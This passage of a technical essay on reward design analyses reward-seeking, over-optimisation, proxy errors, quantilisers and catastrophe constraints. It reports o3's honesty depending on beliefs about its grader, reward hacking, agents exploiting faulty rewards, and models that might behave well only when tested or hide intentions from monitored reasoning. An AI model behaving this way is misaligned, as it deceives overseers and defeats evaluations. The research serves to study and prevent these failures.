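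The late version of o3 illustrates how the 2018 definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same model. After reading that its grader rewards honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, so it would score highly on a behavioural test under those conditions. By Christiano's definition it was not aligned with its developers in either condition, because its behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader. (The documents changed the weights, so strictly the comparison is between two slightly different policies and gives indirect evidence about the original.) Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish between a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. The second model would have no reason to please graders that could no longer affect it.

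The effect may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find it. One student project on one model is modest evidence, but the o3 experiments also concern a single run, and their trend varied across evaluations.

A formula from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) helps to explain when a trait like this would spread. It comes from population genetics and predicts the growth of a behaviour during reinforcement learning from how common the behaviour already is and how much extra reward it earns. For two competing behaviours, let $p$ be the share of the first and $g$ the extra reward it earns over the second. The log-odds $L$ of the first behaviour then change at a rate of

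$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, p(1-p)$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training set-up. At a given $g$, a behaviour that starts at 1% gains log-odds about 25 times more slowly than one that starts at 50%, so two models trained on the same reward can end up with different habits because they began with different ones. After fitting the constant to a single run, the developers used a related equation to predict how much each component of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79.

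If the grader always rewards exactly what the developers intend, then seeking its approval and doing what they intend earn the same reward. In the same formula, $g$ is then 0, and training does not change the balance between the two. Once the grader makes mistakes that a model can anticipate, $g$ becomes positive and reward-seeking spreads. Better graders therefore help by removing the advantage of reward-seeking, but they do not remove reward-seeking that is already there. The report also describes a successful use of such predictions, in which developers designed filters and changes to the reward that suppressed habits like needless formatting.

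Training on more varied tasks may also make reward-seeking more likely to win out. In a toy model presented in *Physics of RL* (2026), enough diversity allows reward-seeking to dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start. This is because a strategy of working out what the grader will reward is reinforced in every environment, while a habit that works in only one environment is reinforced only there. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. Researchers could use such measurements to test qualitative arguments like this one.

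The argument about diversity roughly matches the possibility that Turner left open for broad training, but it does not favour reward-seeking alone. Doing what the developers intended also works in every environment with a sound grader. Diversity favours both strategies over narrow habits like running to the right, and which of the two training produces would then depend on errors in the grading.

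### Whether the reward was merely incomplete

A defender of the reward-level view can answer much of this by placing the fault in the reward. In CoinRun, no reward the agent ever received distinguished the coin from the end of the level. On this view, the reward was incomplete outside the training data, and the policy failed to pursue a distinction it had never been trained to make.

Whether the CoinRun reward was correct depends on what "the reward" refers to. If it means the reward function, the reward was correct and the fault was in the policy. Like the maze reward, the function was complete, because it also covered levels that nobody had built yet.

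If "the reward" means the scores that training used, it was incomplete. But those scores do not exist before training, because the policy's own attempts generate them. Whether they are sufficient depends on the starting weights, the order in which the network tries things and how simple the competing policies are. So a developer could not inspect the reward in advance to establish that it was aligned, and being able to do this was the main attraction of the reward-level view. And if every misbehaving policy is taken as proof that its reward was incomplete, then "the reward was aligned" means only that the policy turned out well.

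The objection is still useful when it identifies something specific to add. For example, more episodes with the cheese in random places help the mouse learn the better policy. In the experiment with the wrong test cases, the labels were correct on the test problems too, and the same judge would have rejected the hacks that appeared there, so nothing was missing outside the training data. The labels did not cover the model's reasoning. A developer could score that as well, at the risk of teaching the model to keep its intentions out of its reasoning.

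The usual remedy for a wrong goal is to add situations in which the proxy and the real objective differ, but this is less effective against reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker that correctly predicts its grader will score well in the new situations too. *Reward Function Design* makes a similar point about dishonesty, since a penalty for lying looks the same in training as a penalty for being caught lying. It calls rewards that depend only on outward behaviour and the state of the world "behaviorist", and argues that a safer reward would have to depend partly on what happens inside the system. Computing such a reward would involve examining the policy itself.

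None of these cases is a counterexample to the formal definition of an aligned objective. The definition covers only ε-maximisers, and an agent that runs past coins is not one in the new levels for any small ε. Leike and colleagues' proof that a correct reward exists has the same limitation. If any aligned behaviour is possible, one can define a reward that is given only for histories of such behaviour, and every optimal policy for that reward is then aligned. To use either result, a developer has to know that the trained policy is close to optimal in the world where it will operate, which is a fact about the policy.

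Policies, like reward functions, have situations in which they haven't been tested. The CoinRun agent looked aligned until someone moved the coin, and a more capable system might behave well only when it detects a test. But the CoinRun agent's policy determined what it would do in the new levels before anyone had built them. The reward function also had values for those levels, but they didn't affect the agent because its training was over. If a system instead uses its reward function to choose between plans while it operates, the reward function is part of the policy, so inspecting it means inspecting part of the policy.

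## How errors in the reward affect the policy

Any reward that stands in for human evaluation probably contains errors, so a developer inspecting it needs to know which errors matter. One can treat training as a map from reward functions to policies. If small errors in the reward always led to small changes in the policy, a nearly correct reward would be good enough.

### Jumps in the optimal policy

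A small error in the reward can completely change the optimal policy. Suppose a system can choose between two options with rewards of 1.00 and 0.99. The optimal policy always takes the first. If an error raises the second reward by 0.02 to 1.01, the optimal policy always takes the second option instead.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses this kind of jump in general. Optimal values change smoothly with the reward, so if no reward is wrong by more than $e$ and the discount factor is $\gamma$, each optimal value is wrong by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. But the optimal policy can change abruptly, because wherever two or more actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make any one of them the only optimal action. A policy that always took another of the tied actions must then switch to it entirely. A policy that chose equally among $m$ tied actions must move $(m-1)/m$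 of its probability, which is at least half.

An action stays optimal despite errors of up to $e$ in each reward if its value exceeds that of every alternative by more than $2e/(1-\gamma)$. In the example, which has only one step, a lead of 0.01 protects against errors below 0.005 in each reward. In a long task with $\gamma = 0.99$, the same lead protects only against errors below 0.00005. Xu expects ties and near-ties to be common in language models, because a text often has several equally good continuations.

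A large change in behaviour can do little harm. If the original rewards of 1.00 and 0.99 were correct, the switch reduced the true reward by only 0.01. In longer tasks, an error of at most $e$ in every reward can overstate the value of the chosen policy by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$ and understate the value of the best policy by the same amount, so the loss of true reward is at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$.

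The jumps are more worrying where the training reward has a tie and human evaluation does not. Xu gives the example of a "clever slacker", a language model that earns reward for correct answers but none for following instructions about format. Correct answers earn the same reward in the right or wrong format, though people may care a great deal about the difference. Even a slight accidental preference in the reward can then decide which format the optimal policy uses every time. The bound on the loss does not help here, because the reward left out something large and so was never nearly correct.

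Designers can also use this sensitivity. Among answers that earn the same reward for correctness, any penalty on length makes the shortest one strictly best. Xu suggests this is why small changes to a reward can produce abrupt changes in a model's style. The proofs are about optimal policies, though. During training, a behaviour that earns only 0.01 more reward may become common very slowly.

### A penalty for departing from the reference policy

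With the usual penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from a reference policy, Zeng and colleagues give the optimal policy as $\pi^{\star}(y|x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$. If the reference policy chooses the two options equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy chooses the first with probability 0.525, because its reward is 0.01 higher, which multiplies its odds by $e^{0.1}$. Adding 0.02 to the second option's reward makes it the preferred option, but reduces the probability of choosing the first only to 0.475.

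Xu proves a bound of this kind for training with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its choices and is equivalent to the penalty when the reference policy is uniform. If no reward changes by more than $e$, the share of probability that moves in any state is at most

$$\frac{e}{2\beta(1-\gamma)}$$

For the two options, the bound is 0.1, twice the actual change of 0.05. The bound grows as the penalty weakens, and the jump eventually returns. With $\beta = 0.001$, the same error of 0.02 reduces the first option's probability from 0.99995 to 0.00005. A strong penalty also has a drawback, because the policy keeps choosing options that could have been identified as worse. Xu gives the example of slightly false answers that score almost as well as true ones.

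The bound requires the error to be small for every response, whereas developers usually measure a reward model's average error. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, point out that a small average error on the reference policy's outputs does not guarantee that the resulting policy is good. The exponential in the closed form gives most weight to high-scoring responses, including those scored too high by mistake.

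Suppose the reference policy gives a bad response once in 10,000 times, and the reward model scores it one point above all the others when it should have scored no higher. If it should have scored the same, the mean squared error is only 0.0001. The optimal policy gives the bad response about 0.03% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 69% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. Higuchi and colleagues derive a similar trade-off for a simple neural reward model, in which lowering $\beta$ increases the reward the policy can gain but also magnifies errors in the learned reward.

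Rearranging the closed form gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\star}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it does not affect behaviour. If the reference policy gives every response some probability, each reward function has exactly one optimal policy. Each policy that gives every response some probability is also optimal for exactly one reward function, up to a constant for each prompt. Without the penalty, many reward functions can share an optimal policy, and one reward function can have several.

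This correspondence removes part of the question of where alignment belongs. Once $\beta$ and the reference policy are fixed, a reward function and its *optimal* policy contain the same information, and it hardly matters which of them one calls aligned. But the reward function alone is no longer enough to determine the answer, because the same reward has different optimal policies at different values of $\beta$. A correct ranking is not enough either. If 1% of the reference policy's responses are unacceptable, reducing this to 0.1% requires acceptable responses to score about 0.23 higher when $\beta = 0.1$, and about 2.3 higher when $\beta = 1$. (This assumes that all acceptable responses have one score and all unacceptable ones another.)

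Under this correspondence, the trained policy is optimal for some reward, but not necessarily the one it was trained on. Suppose training leaves the first option with a probability of 0.7 instead of the optimal 0.525. That policy is exactly optimal for a reward in which the first option leads by about 0.085, but the lead in the training reward was 0.01. A developer can calculate this difference, which is a version of Leike and colleagues' reward-result gap, but doing so requires the trained policy's probabilities as well as the training reward.

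### Means treated as ends

In the two-option example, the policies on either side of the jump were almost equally good. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a case in which the policy on one side is the worst available. The error in the reward is the common one of giving credit for a step towards a goal as though the step were valuable in itself.

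Their world has three states: the *common* state, with a reward of 0; the *means*, with a reward of −1; and the *end*, with a reward of $M$. An agent in the common state that tries to move to the means succeeds with probability $\epsilon$ at each step (this is not the ε in ε-maximiser). From the means it can stay or move to the end, and from the end it always returns to the common state.

If $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $M = 10$, an agent that always tries to move on spends an average of ten steps in the common state, one in the means and one in the end. It collects 9 points in 12 steps, or 0.75 per step, which is the highest possible average. The lowest possible average is −1, which an agent gets by staying at the means forever.

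| State | Share of time under the best policy | True reward | Long-run value relative to the common state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10/12 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | 1/12 | −1 | 7.5 |
| End | 1/12 | 10 | 9.25 |

The last column shows how much more true reward an agent can expect in the long run by starting in each state instead of the common one. The means has a high value despite its negative reward because an agent there is one step from the end.

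Suppose the proxy reward is correct except at the means, where it gives $p$. Staying there yields $p$ per step, while going round the loop yields an average of $(p+10)/12$, so staying is better when $p$ exceeds 10/11, about 0.909. At $p = 0.9$ the proxy overstates the reward at the means by 1.9 points, but its optimal policy is still the right one, so a developer who tested the resulting behaviour would find nothing wrong. At $p = 0.92$ the agent stays at the means permanently, and the average true reward falls from 0.75 to −1.

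Marklund and colleagues also consider a proxy that mixes reward and long-run value, with weight $w$ on value and $1-w$ on reward. With these numbers, the means earns $-1 + 8.5w$ and the end earns $10 - 0.75w$. The optimal policy switches to staying at the means when $w$ exceeds about 0.223. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $M = 1{,}000$, the threshold falls to about 0.002. Their main theorem is that for any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, optimising the proxy produces the worst possible policy if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

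This mistake can enter a learned reward without anyone making a wrong choice. People comparing two one-step clips from the same starting state will probably prefer the clip that ends in the more promising position, but the usual method of fitting a reward model assumes that they judged only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons connecting all the states, the fitted reward then equals the long-run value, up to a constant. Under that fitted reward, the agent in the example would earn 7.5 for every step at the means and only about 1.4 per step for going round the loop. With longer clips, the fitted reward becomes a mixture of the true reward and the long-run value.

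Potential-based shaping also rewards the agent for reaching promising states, but it gives no extra reward for staying in one, whereas the faulty proxy rewards the agent again at every step it stays there.

Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make a world sensitive to this error: states with high reward are hard to revisit, and the agent can remain in states that are promising but unrewarding. They cite a 2018 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. Trained on a learned reward, the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also give the hypothetical example of an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. Getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is a step towards a cure, but a cured patient stops coming. A therapist that earns reward for each short abstention therefore does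 best by never building up to longer ones.

They acknowledge that their exact definition of mixing is unlikely to hold for real reward models. The problem also seems less likely when a language model receives one score for a complete response, because it can't return to an intermediate step and collect the score again. Agents rewarded for progress on long tasks could repeat a step to collect its reward again.

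### Harmful proxies in a finite world

The proxy in the last example was wrong about one state in three. One might hope that a reward with a much lower error rate would be safe. Cross and colleagues examine this hope in a world with finitely many states, each worth between 0 and 1 to people. A proxy passes their test if it gives the wrong value to no more than a certain share of the states. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it ever more strongly always drives human value to its minimum, whatever the starting probabilities and the method of optimisation. (The standard is the worst state available, not the no-agent baseline that Marklund and colleagues use.)

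If people do not regard any state as perfect, and do not value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test whenever the permitted share is at least one state. The proof idea is simple. Take the worst state and give it a value of 1, which makes it the proxy's favourite. Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches:

| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Value under the proxy |
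|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three of the four switch settings, but a strong enough optimiser will still crash the trains. With 20 switches there would be about a million settings, and a wrong value for just one of them could cause a crash. A tester who checked 1,000 settings at random would miss the wrong value about 99.9% of the time.

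Perfect states provide some protection. If going straight on were worth 1, an error at the crash state could only produce a tie, because no value can exceed 1. To rank the crash higher, the proxy would also have to undervalue going straight on. In general, when people assign at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy needs one more wrong state than there are perfect states. But this protection depends on the upper limit. Cross and colleagues also study a bounded continuous world, where a proxy counts as wrong only if it misses by more than a set tolerance. Catastrophic proxies exist there however strict the test.

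These theorems prove that harmful proxies exist, so a low error rate cannot by itself guarantee that a reward is safe to maximise. They do not show that training finds such proxies, or how often it would. Suppose an error replaced the value of one of the four railway settings, chosen at random, with a random number between 0 and 1. The result would be catastrophic only if the error affected the crash setting and the new value exceeded 0.9, which has a probability of 1 in 40. Real training errors are not random in this way. A neural network usually gives similar scores to similar inputs, which probably makes isolated errors rarer but could make the scores wrong across a whole region of inputs.

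### What a policy can learn from a reward

The errors so far have affected which policy is optimal. A reward can also rank every response correctly and still train a policy badly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, distinguish a reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly, from its *reward variance*:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

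Reward variance measures how widely scores vary across the outputs the policy is likely to produce. If these outputs all score almost the same, each training update changes their probabilities very little, even if the reward ranks them correctly.

Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Dividing all rewards by ten preserves their ranking but reduces the variance a hundredfold, which raises this lower bound by a factor of about 4.6. If training also penalises departure from the reference policy, with weight $\beta$, dividing the rewards by ten changes the optimal policy in the same way as multiplying $\beta$ by ten.

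They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model in the proof scores one very good response far above everything else, so training moves quickly towards that response even though the model ranks the others almost entirely wrongly. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response.

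For the experiments, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five other reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, varying how many of these used outputs from the policy they were about to train. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the true rewards while keeping their order. After putting all the rewards on the same scale, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on each of the six and on the true reward.

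| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own outputs | Accuracy on other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned only from other outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training data), training on one of the learned rewards worked better than training on the true reward. After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the increase in true reward was 0.83. The correlation for accuracy was −0.28 when accuracy was measured on the policy's own outputs and −0.51 when it was measured on other outputs. An average of variance and accuracy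 had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlations do not mean that accuracy is harmful. Accurate models also reached a given level of true reward while changing the starting policy less.

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models using four publicly available reward models. Which reward model increased true reward the most depended on the starting policy. One of the four had the highest variance in its scores for every policy, so it produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in true reward. Their theory explains why no single ranking of reward models can be right for all policies. A reward model may clearly separate the responses that one policy tends to give but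 barely distinguish those that another tends to give.

A benchmark that scores reward models in isolation leaves out the starting policy, which also affects the trained policy. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the optimal policy does not depend on it. However, the policy a developer actually gets after a few epochs depends on it, so two developers who start from different policies and use the same reward could reasonably disagree about whether that reward was a good one.

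### Stopping short of the optimum

In many of these examples the damage appears at or near the optimum, so a policy may be acceptable because training never gets that far. Cross and colleagues describe a *Boltzmann optimiser* that has the same form as the optimal policy under a penalty, with optimising power equal to $1/\beta$. To illustrate with the railway proxy, suppose the starting policy crashes the trains once in 1,000 times and chooses equally among the other three settings, although the proxy rates a crash as the best outcome.

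| Penalty strength | Probability of a crash | Expected value to people |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.1% | 0.67 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| β = 0.02 | 31% | 0.62 |
| β = 0.01 | 98.5% | 0.01 |

At first, optimisation mostly moves probability from the slower routes to the best one, which the proxy scores correctly. The crash is rare at the start and comes to dominate only later. At β = 0.1 the policy is much better on average than the one it started from, even though its reward is catastrophic by Cross and colleagues' definition. But the probability of a crash has risen sevenfold, so a policy that just met the limit of δ = 0.001 at the start no longer meets it.

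Experiments with language models often show a similar rise and fall, called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton established the pattern in 2023 using one reward model as the true reward and others, trained on its judgements, as proxies. They measured optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler divergence $K$, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's. For the simple method of sampling $n$ responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives their fitted curve in a form equivalent to

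$$\text{gain in true reward} = d_1\sqrt{K} - d_2 K$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $K = (d_1/2d_2)^2$ and has vanished completely by four times that value.

An imperfect proxy can also produce curves other than this one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues that found others, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by an improvement. When the decline is immediate, any amount of optimisation makes the outcome worse, and stopping early only limits the loss.

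Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy can usefully move given the amount of preference data behind its reward. In their model, each response has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the developer has $M$ comparisons between responses. A given prompt makes a share $p$ of all responses relevant. The average gain over a policy that ignores the rewards is then at most

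$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first term limits the gain because a policy close to the reference cannot be very selective, and the second because the data contain information about only a limited number of responses. With $p = 1$, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the largest useful $K$ only from about 7.6 to 14.5, and the largest possible gain from 3.9σ to 5.4σ.

This theory explains why the gain levels off, but it does not fully explain why it then falls. The proof that the limit is roughly achievable uses a proxy that is the best estimate of the true reward the data allow. Maximising such an estimate within a larger budget never lowers the expected true reward. The expected true reward can fall only if the proxy uses the data less well, as a trained neural network presumably does.

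Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. The proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and were trained on 600 to 300,000 of that model's judgements. The peak gain grew roughly as the square root of $\log M$, with $R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy, the data were also consistent with growth in proportion to $\log M$, but growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. The researchers selected or reweighted sampled responses rather than training a policy by reinforcement learning.

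They also found each peak by consulting the true reward, which developers don't have. The proxy score doesn't show where the peak is, because it keeps rising after the true reward has begun to fall. Developers often train for only a few epochs, and Razin and colleagues found that longer training on a learned reward could lower the true reward. But limiting epochs is a crude safeguard. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, can over-optimise before completing even one. Developers can also collect new judgements and retrain the reward model as the policy changes. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wolf and colleagues found that this slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

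True reward can also fall abruptly after its peak as systems become more capable. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine faulty rewards in four simulated settings: traffic control, a pandemic response, insulin dosing and a video game. Five of the nine led to policies with low true reward. In four of these five, true reward fell sharply once the agent passed a certain size.

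In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, slightly slowing the cars already on the road. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, so that the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car never completed its journey. Both sizes of network had the same reward function, but only the larger ones found the policy that exploited it, so designers who tested only the smaller ones would have had reason to think the reward was sound.

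Greater capability did not always lower the true reward. In the video game, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks shot less but scored more because they flew better and survived longer. Pan and colleagues also found that the proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated in most of their cases, including ones that went wrong, so a high correlation is only limited evidence that a more capable agent will do well on the true reward.

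In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues prove a related result for rewards that depend only on outcomes. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, but pursuing a fixed reward with enough capability leads to catastrophe. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes, but as with early stopping, that amount is hard to know.

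Keeping a policy close to a reference policy removes the need to choose when to stop, but if the reference is bad, the policy keeps its faults. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* instead uses the reference policy as a point of comparison, for situations where it is safe but not good enough to imitate. The method trains a policy on the faulty reward, collects people's comparisons of its behaviour with the reference policy's, and uses them to learn a correction to the reward. The correction tends to lower the scores of bad behaviour rather than raise those of good behaviour, and to leave the reward unchanged where it already matches people's preferences. On the benchmarks Pan and colleagues introduced, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives with substantially fewer comparisons.

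Correcting the reward for a few transitions can be enough to restore the best policy. In the three-state example, lowering the reward at the means from 0.92 to 0.90 would do so. But finding the transitions that need correcting involves training a policy and observing which states it visits, because an error in a state that no likely policy visits makes no difference.

Cross and colleagues mention *quantilisers*, which Taylor proposed in 2016, as another way to limit optimisation. A quantiliser picks at random from the top share $q$ of actions, ranked by the proxy, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. If the actions come from a reference policy, this can multiply the probability of any one of them by at most $1/q$. Suppose the reference policy does something disastrous once in 10,000 times. A quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ does so at most once in 1,000 times, even if the proxy gives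 every disaster a top score. With $q = 0.01$, the limit is once in 100.

A limit on $K$ gives weaker protection against rare events because $K$ is an average over all responses. Raising the probability of a disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and scaling down all other probabilities to compensate, gives a $K$ of only about 0.036. Choosing the better of two samples gives a larger $K$, about 0.19, but can at most double the probability of a disaster. Two policies at the same distance from the reference can therefore carry very different risks.

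The quantiliser's guarantee weakens when it makes many decisions in a row, because the increases in probability multiply. With $q = 0.5$, each decision can make an action up to twice as likely as it was under the reference policy, so ten decisions can make a particular sequence of actions up to 1,024 times as likely. Applying the limit to whole plans instead of single actions avoids this, but the reference policy must then be able to produce complete plans worth choosing from.

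## Catastrophe constraints

A quantiliser limits how much likelier a disaster can become than it was under the reference policy. A *catastrophe constraint* limits the probability of disaster directly. The developer chooses a limit δ, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that stay within it:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{P_\pi}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_\pi[R_a(\bar{s}) = 0] \le \delta$$

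The verifier $R_a$ can now be simpler. It only has to reject catastrophic sequences, because the reward can distinguish useful sequences from useless ones. A parked fleet could pass the verifier and still earn less reward than a working fleet.

### Constrained decision processes

Researchers usually study such problems as *constrained Markov decision processes*. These have the same states and actions as ordinary decision processes but several reward functions. The policy has to maximise the expected total of one of them, $r_0$, while keeping the expected totals of the others above set levels:

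$$\max_\pi V^\pi(r_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi(r_i) \ge \theta_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,n$$

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) suggests that most practical problems are easiest to state with several objectives. One of his examples is driverless car software, which has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort.

These limits apply to averages, whereas a catastrophe constraint applies to a probability. The probability can be written as an average by assigning a cost of 1 to the first catastrophe in a run and 0 to everything else, provided that the state records whether a catastrophe has already occurred. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with humanoid and flying robots, instead counts every unsafe step. In a run with steps 0 to $T$, an unsafe step has a cost of $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ and a safe one has a cost of $-\delta/(T+1)$,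 so the total is the number of unsafe steps minus $\delta$. If the average total is at most 0, the average number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$, and so is the probability of at least one. The converse does not hold. For example, if every catastrophe lasts ten steps, the cost limit allows a catastrophe with a probability of at most $\delta/10$.

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) sets a budget for each safety cost and caps the probability that the policy exceeds it. Whether the policy exceeds a budget depends on the whole trajectory, so the policy can use a summary of the trajectory so far as well as the current state. A system that has nearly used up its budget may need to act more cautiously than one that has just started.

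### A limit on a policy in a world

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes expected cost as $J_c(\pi, f)$, where $\pi$ is the policy and $f$ describes how the world changes, and requires every policy the system executes while learning to keep this cost within the limit. The reward function does not appear in this expression. The probability of catastrophe is defined only for a policy acting in a particular world. In the fleet example, Carry meets a limit of δ = 0.001 where accidents happen once in 10,000 sequences, but exceeds it on icy roads, where they happen once in 500.

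The definition of an (ε, δ)-aligned objective also includes a δ, but there the reward function itself has to keep bad policies from being near-optimal. A catastrophe constraint instead excludes those policies from $\Pi$. If $\Pi$ contains only policies within the limit, every reward function is an (ε, δ)-aligned objective for every ε, even one that rewards crashing. The developer no longer has to find a reward whose near-optimal policies are all safe, but still has to establish which policies belong in $\Pi$, and that requires evidence about policies.

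*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* also distinguishes a limit on a policy's expected cost from the probability that learning selects a policy that exceeds it. The paper's safety theorem bounds that probability, but a policy within the limit can still have a high cost on some runs. If a developer is 95% confident that a policy's risk is below 1 in 1,000, raising that confidence to 99% would not make the policy safer.

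### How large a penalty has to be

A developer could instead leave $\Pi$ alone and charge for catastrophes in the reward. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that almost any reward function becomes aligned if one replaces it with

$$R + c\,(R_a - 1)$$

where $c$ is very large. Accepted sequences keep their reward and rejected ones lose $c$. The remark does not specify how large $c$ has to be or which cases "almost" excludes, but a short argument settles both.

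Let $p(\pi)$ be the probability that a policy produces a rejected sequence, and $J(\pi)$ its expected reward before the penalty. Its expected reward after the penalty is $J(\pi) - c\,p(\pi)$. Suppose that some available policy $\pi_0$ never causes a catastrophe, and that the expected rewards of any two available policies differ by at most $B$. An ε-maximiser of the new reward cannot score more than ε below $\pi_0$, so

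$$J(\pi) - c\,p(\pi) \ge J(\pi_0) - \epsilon$$

Rearranging gives $c\,p(\pi) \le J(\pi) - J(\pi_0) + \epsilon \le B + \epsilon$. Every ε-maximiser therefore has a catastrophe probability of at most $(B+\epsilon)/c$, which is within the limit whenever

$$c \ge \frac{B + \epsilon}{\delta}$$

If even the safest available policy has some probability $p_{\min}$ of catastrophe, the same argument gives $(B+\epsilon)/(\delta - p_{\min})$, which grows without bound as $p_{\min}$ approaches δ. If $p_{\min}$ is greater than δ, no value of $c$ is enough, because every available policy exceeds the limit.

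The fleet's original reward gave Carry 0.90, Empty 0.95 and Park 0.40. Their probabilities of an unacceptable sequence were 0.0001, 1 and 0 respectively. The rewards span 0.55, so a penalty of 600 is enough for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.001.

| Penalty $c$ | Carry | Empty | Park | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.40 | Empty |
| 600 | 0.84 | −599.05 | 0.40 | Carry |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | −4,999.05 | 0.40 | Carry and Park tie |
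| 11,000 | −0.20 | −10,999.05 | 0.40 | Park |

Setting the penalty $c$ to 600 changes the optimal policy from Empty to Carry, as would any value between about 0.05 and 5,000. Above 5,000, the expected penalty from one accident in 10,000 sequences exceeds the 0.50 that Carry earns over Park, so the optimal policy leaves the cars parked. The reward is still an aligned objective, because parked cars cause no accidents, but a company that wants to carry passengers should not make $c$ as large as it can.

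The penalty allows a larger absolute training error, but it gives no extra protection if training errors grow in proportion to the size of the rewards. When the fleet could mix Carry and Empty, the reward for completed journeys was aligned only for ε up to about 0.00054. With the original reward and $c = 600$, the limit is about 0.54, but the difference between Carry and Empty is also larger, at about 600 instead of 0.6. The margin is 0.09% of that difference in both cases.

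A large $c$ also magnifies the effect of the verifier's mistakes. If the verifier wrongly rejects one in 1,000 of Carry's good sequences, $c = 600$ lowers Carry's expected reward by another 0.60, to 0.24, and Park becomes optimal. The same mistakes do less damage under a constraint with δ = 0.001. Carry's apparent risk rises to 0.0011, so if the company can mix policies, it can still carry passengers about 91% of the time.

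### A mixture that no penalty selects

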